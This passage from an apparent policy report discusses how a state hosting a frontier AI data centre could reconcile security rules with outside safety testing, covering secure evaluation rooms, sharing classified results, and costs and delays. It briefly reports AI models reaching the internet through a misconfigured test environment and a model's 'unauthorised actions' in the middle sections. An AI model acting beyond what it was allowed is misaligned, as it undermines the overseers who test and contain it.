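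Security and safety rules conflict most over which programs evaluators can run. The SL5 Standard allows only tested and signed programs to run in an enclave, but the Code calls for open-ended testing, in which evaluators follow up a surprising answer with a new test. If each new program needed two days of security review, evaluators could fit at most ten rounds into the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. The developer could avoid most of this delay by approving a set of testing tools in advance and letting evaluators change the prompts and settings freely.

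Sending a model's internal signals out to evaluators is rarely practical. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 numbers of 16 bits for every token it processes, or 25.6 million bits per token in total. Over a connection limited to 1 megabit a second, the internal signals behind one 1,000-word answer would take more than nine hours to leave the enclave, while the answer would take a fraction of a second. Evaluators who need only answers can therefore work from outside the enclave, but those who study the model's internal workings must work inside it.

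#### Vetted evaluators in a secure room

The usual remedy is to vet the evaluators and have them work in a secure testing room. The Code allows access on the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies, and requires evaluators to have their own security procedures and protect commercial secrets. At the example facility, the room could be in the same building as the model. Ten copies of a 1-terabyte model would need 130 chips, less than 0.4% of the site's total. Agreeing on who may enter would be harder. The host state could nominate evaluators, both governments could vet them, and the developer could reject a candidate within a fixed time if it gave a security reason.

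The best evidence that this can work is that developers have repeatedly trusted CAISI with unreleased models that lacked safeguards. Outside testing also led to the repair of Anthropic's safeguards. But CAISI is a US government body that mostly tests American models, and a developer may have less trust in evaluators chosen by a foreign host.

Some evidence also supports the developer's objection. An outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment let Anthropic's models reach the internet in the three incidents the company disclosed, and a contractor was among those who got into Mythos in April. Vetting would not have prevented the misconfiguration, because the evaluator meant no harm, but a secure room might have if engineers had checked its connections before the test. The incidents are therefore a reason to have evaluators test in a well-built room instead of on their own machines, but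 not a reason to shut them out.

There seems to be no published comparison of how many dangers evaluators find in a secure room and with ordinary access. Until there is one, a host state could ask evaluators to list every test that the security rules prevented. If the list were long, the developer's claim that its model had passed would deserve less weight.

### Test results that the host state cannot see

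Suppose CAISI finds that the frontier developer's new model can break into the control systems of power grids, and classifies the result. The developer and the US government know this, but the host state that supplies the facility's electricity does not. It therefore cannot warn its grid company, and it has no reason to guard the building more heavily, although the model inside has become a more attractive target. Secrecy would then harm the host state's security as well as its safety.

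As with incident reports, the details of test results could help attackers. If the test questions became public, they could also end up in training data, and a developer could no longer tell whether a model had the ability being tested or had memorised the answers.

Both worries apply much more to the method than to the conclusion. The home state could tell the host that a model has a dangerous cyber ability, how serious it is and which safeguard should contain it, while keeping the questions and transcripts secret. The Code also mentions proxy evaluations for classified materials, which are unclassified tests that stand in for the secret ones. A host state could run these itself, but it would have to trust the home state that they measured nearly the same thing.

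American groups have asked their own government for a similar division. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to show its framework for vetting models only to companies that might take part. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 organisations ranging from Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions but asked for the release of the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. ARI argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. A start-up in a host state would face the same disadvantage because it could not prepare for a standard it had not seen.

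EU host states have another source, the developer's report to the European AI Office, which must include all the evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's serious risks and at least five random samples from each relevant test. But the developer has to attach outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, so a report on a classified US test could be left out.

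The evidence that governments can share findings comes mainly from the United Kingdom. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. More recently, the UK institute tested Mythos 5, and Anthropic publicly described the model's unauthorised actions. These cases show that a foreign government can examine an American model and that the public can learn from the results. But the UK is one of America's closest intelligence partners and its institute has skilled staff, while a middle-sized host state has less to offer in return.

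The US framework may stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments; Conner lists this as an unanswered question. A host state should get an answer before it grants a permit, while it still has bargaining power. The permit could require the developer to say whether a model running at the site is a covered frontier model, and to confirm in writing that it has implemented the safeguards recommended after any government test. If US law forbids an answer, the developer would have to say so. The host state could then limit the model to less sensitive uses or insist on its own test.

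### Do safety conditions drive investment away?

Governments often hesitate to set safety conditions because they fear that companies will build elsewhere. A common argument is that security conditions do not drive companies away, because companies already want protection from theft and must meet the conditions to get chips. If that were true, a host state would have an economic reason to set security conditions but no safety conditions.

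Nobody appears to have measured how safety conditions affect where companies build data centres. Most of the available evidence shows what officials believe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US government opposed state laws on frontier AI because it worried that overregulation would discourage development. Neither that worry nor the state laws concern where chips are located.

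The evidence against the other half of the argument is better. A G42 executive blamed US security conditions for lost customers, and companies delayed or cancelled billions of dollars of AI cloud business after the remote-access rule. Some of that business came from customers the rule was meant to stop, but the delays and cancellations show that a security condition can cost a host state a great deal of investment. The US government has also treated security testing as a burden. PBS reported that the 30-day review in the June order was shorter than some in the industry had expected, and that President Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

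Security conditions often come with a reward. Microsoft said it obtained chip export licences for the UAE largely because it met strict security conditions. A host state's safety conditions bring no extra chips. This difference comes from US policy and could change if Washington made safety a condition of chip exports, as Belfield proposes.

#### Cost and delay

The direct cost of testing is small for a large facility. Ten evaluators working for 20 business days at $2,000 a day each would cost $400,000. The example facility draws about 49 megawatts if each of its 35,000 chips needs 1.4 kilowatts. At that load, a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour in the price of electricity would change its annual bill by about $4.3 million, more than ten times the cost of the evaluators. Electricity prices would therefore matter much more than evaluators' fees to a company choosing a site on cost.

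Delay could matter more. The developer could keep serving its older model during the test, so the chips would rarely stand idle, but it might lose customers to a rival with a newer model. If the chips did stand idle, each month would waste about $17 million, assuming they cost $1 billion and last five years. A review with no deadline would be worse, because the developer could not plan around it.

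It also matters whether a rule applies to the model or to the data centre. The EU's safety duties apply to any model offered in Europe, wherever its chips are, so a developer can't avoid them by moving from Finland to Morocco. Four leading US developers signed the Code, which suggests that they would rather comply than give up the market. A condition in a data-centre permit applies only to that site, so a company can avoid it by building across the border. When Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, mainly because of their power use, much of the growth went to Johor in neighbouring Malaysia. But a four-week test is a much weaker reason to leave than a pause in approvals.

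A host state that wants to keep investment should therefore worry less about what its tests cost than about how long and predictable they are. It could accept a recent evaluation done for the EU or CAISI instead of repeating it, if it could see the results. It could also set a deadline of 20 business days, after which the developer could start serving the model to a limited number of users while the evaluators finished. Agreeing on the same terms with neighbouring states would remove much of the reason to build across the border.
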